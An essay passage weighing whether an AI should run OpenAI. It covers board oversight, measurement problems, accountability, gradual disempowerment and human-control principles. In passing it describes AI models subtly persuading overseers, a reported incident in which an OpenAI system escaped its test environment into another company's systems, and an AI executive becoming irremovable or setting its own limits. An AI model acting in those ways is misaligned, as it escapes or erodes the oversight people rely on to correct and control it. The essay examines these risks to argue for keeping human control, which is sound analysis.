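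An AI manager could become an AI ruler without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose the AI writes every report the directors read and conducts every important negotiation. After five years, the executives who once did this work have left. The directors can still vote to remove the AI, but they don't because nobody could take over immediately.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman but couldn't keep the company together without him. That June, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that it was important that the board could fire him. In November the nonprofit's board fired him, giving only vague reasons, and within five days it was clear that he would return and that the board would change, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. An AI that did most of the company's work could be even harder to replace.

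### Testing Altman's argument

Altman's reasoning in the Forbes profile is short, but it needs several premises:

1. OpenAI is trying to build AI that can run companies better than people can.
2. It will succeed, and such an AI will run OpenAI better than Altman does.
3. Whoever or whatever runs a company best should run it.
4. A company that sells such an AI to others should be willing to use it itself.

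If all four are true, OpenAI should let the AI run the company. The first describes OpenAI's aim accurately enough. The second is a forecast that the shops neither confirm nor refute, and the third is the weak one.

Whether an AI could run OpenAI better than Altman depends on how performance is measured. Andon Labs ranked its 15 businesses by profit, and Astra came first without selling anything because it did little and so spent little. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which no quarterly figure measures. An AI that doubled OpenAI's revenue but neglected safety could appear to do much better than Altman while doing the job much worse.

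The directors would also have to judge whether Altman or the AI was doing better. They could record every major decision on which the two disagreed and later work out which had been right. If the AI was right 60% of the time, they would need about 190 disagreements to distinguish its record from a coin toss with reasonable statistical confidence, which would take nearly ten years at 20 disagreements a year. If it was right 80% of the time, about 20 would be enough, so they could recognize a far better AI within a year or so. These estimates are optimistic, because the company can follow only one of the two recommendations and nobody sees how the other would have turned out.

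Altman has given a reason to doubt directors' judgment of an AI running OpenAI. In the interview with Cowen, he said he worried that AI models could "accidentally take over the world" by subtly persuading people of things without intending to (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, 2025). Directors who spend years reading an AI's explanations of its own decisions would be especially exposed to such persuasion.

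A mistaken handover would matter less if the board could easily undo it. The board could keep a human deputy who knows the business, have outsiders write some of the reports, and require the AI's appointment to lapse each year unless the directors renew it. These precautions cost money and slow decisions, so a company under pressure from faster competitors would be tempted to drop them. Without them, acting on the third premise would mean handing over control permanently based on a forecast.

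An AI chief executive might also be harder to hold accountable for harm. People who were harmed could still sue OpenAI and might be compensated. But the company would pay the damages, and much of what deters a human executive is personal, such as dismissal, disgrace and, in serious cases, prison. It isn't clear that any of these would affect an AI. Appointing a human chief executive who merely follows the AI's advice wouldn't solve the problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

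The fourth premise is a reasonable test of sincerity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should go first. OpenAI may be one of the worst places to start. Unlike an AI running a furniture company, an AI running OpenAI would decide how closely people supervise AI, how much to spend on safety research and which model should succeed it. When a human executive has a conflict of interest, the board can bring in an outsider to deal with it, but with an AI executive, the obvious experts to consult might be copies of the same AI.

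### The case for going first

Altman is right that consistency matters. If OpenAI told other companies to trust an AI with their biggest decisions but refused to do so itself, customers could reasonably ask what it knew that they didn't. Using the AI in-house would also expose OpenAI to the failures its customers might suffer, and its engineers are well placed to notice and fix them. In New Delhi, Altman argued for introducing AI step by step so that societies can adapt, and a trial in one OpenAI division would fit that approach.

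Better decisions could also be worth a great deal. Human chief executives get tired, protect their reputations and hold on to their jobs too long. They often control what their directors hear, much as an AI might. A board could ask an AI to argue for and against each proposal and keep the full record, which is more than most directors get from a human. If an AI did choose better research projects, refusing to use it could delay new medicines or cheaper energy without the people affected knowing.

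These arguments support giving AI more of the work at OpenAI, starting with advice and then moving to decisions that people can check and reverse. They don't require people to give up the power to remove the AI. A better decision keeps nearly all of its benefit even if a human board could have blocked it.

### The case against handing over authority

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI seizes it. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them. Competition speeds this up, because an organization that keeps slower humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Economic power then brings political and cultural influence, which makes the loss of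 control harder to reverse.

On this view, the main danger is that AI chief executives would spread beyond one company. If an AI-run OpenAI outperformed its rivals, their shareholders would press them to copy it, and each company could reasonably say that it had no choice. OpenAI might also sell the same AI to thousands of companies, which would give one model and its maker control over many important decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's warning in New Delhi that "we can choose to either empower people or concentrate power".

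The argument is uncertain. Owners can use boards, contracts and courts to insist that a company serve them, whether its manager is human or not. Governments can also require human control by law, as Delaware already does for directors. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections weaken as people lose their economic importance. Restrepo's critics raised a similar concern about workers' wages. Nobody knows how strong the effect would be, but it would be very hard to correct late, which is a good reason to keep the power to remove an AI manager from the start.

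On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Legal personhood is the obvious way to make an AI a company officer, and it would let directors blame a defendant that can't suffer punishment. Corporations are legal persons too, but they have human directors and officers. The Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Ordinary business decisions aren't among these, although a decision to release a model that could help someone build a weapon may come close.

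A month later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The principle of human control would rule out an AI ruler, but it might still permit an AI manager if "control" means being able to overrule decisions rather than making them.

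Altman also said in an interview published in September 2026 that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI's biggest wake-up call was an incident in which one of its systems escaped its test environment and got into another company's systems. An AI chief executive would have far wider, authorized access than that system had.

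OpenAI's own rules for its models also assume that people remain in charge. The Model Spec, its public description of how the models should behave, has listed human agency among five values since 29 October 2026. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The document doesn't forbid an AI chief executive, because it governs how models behave rather than who is appointed. But if an AI ran OpenAI, it could end up setting the limits on its own behavior. To prevent that, the Foundation or the board would have to set the limits and check that the AI kept to them, using human staff who understood the models well enough not to rely on the AI's word.
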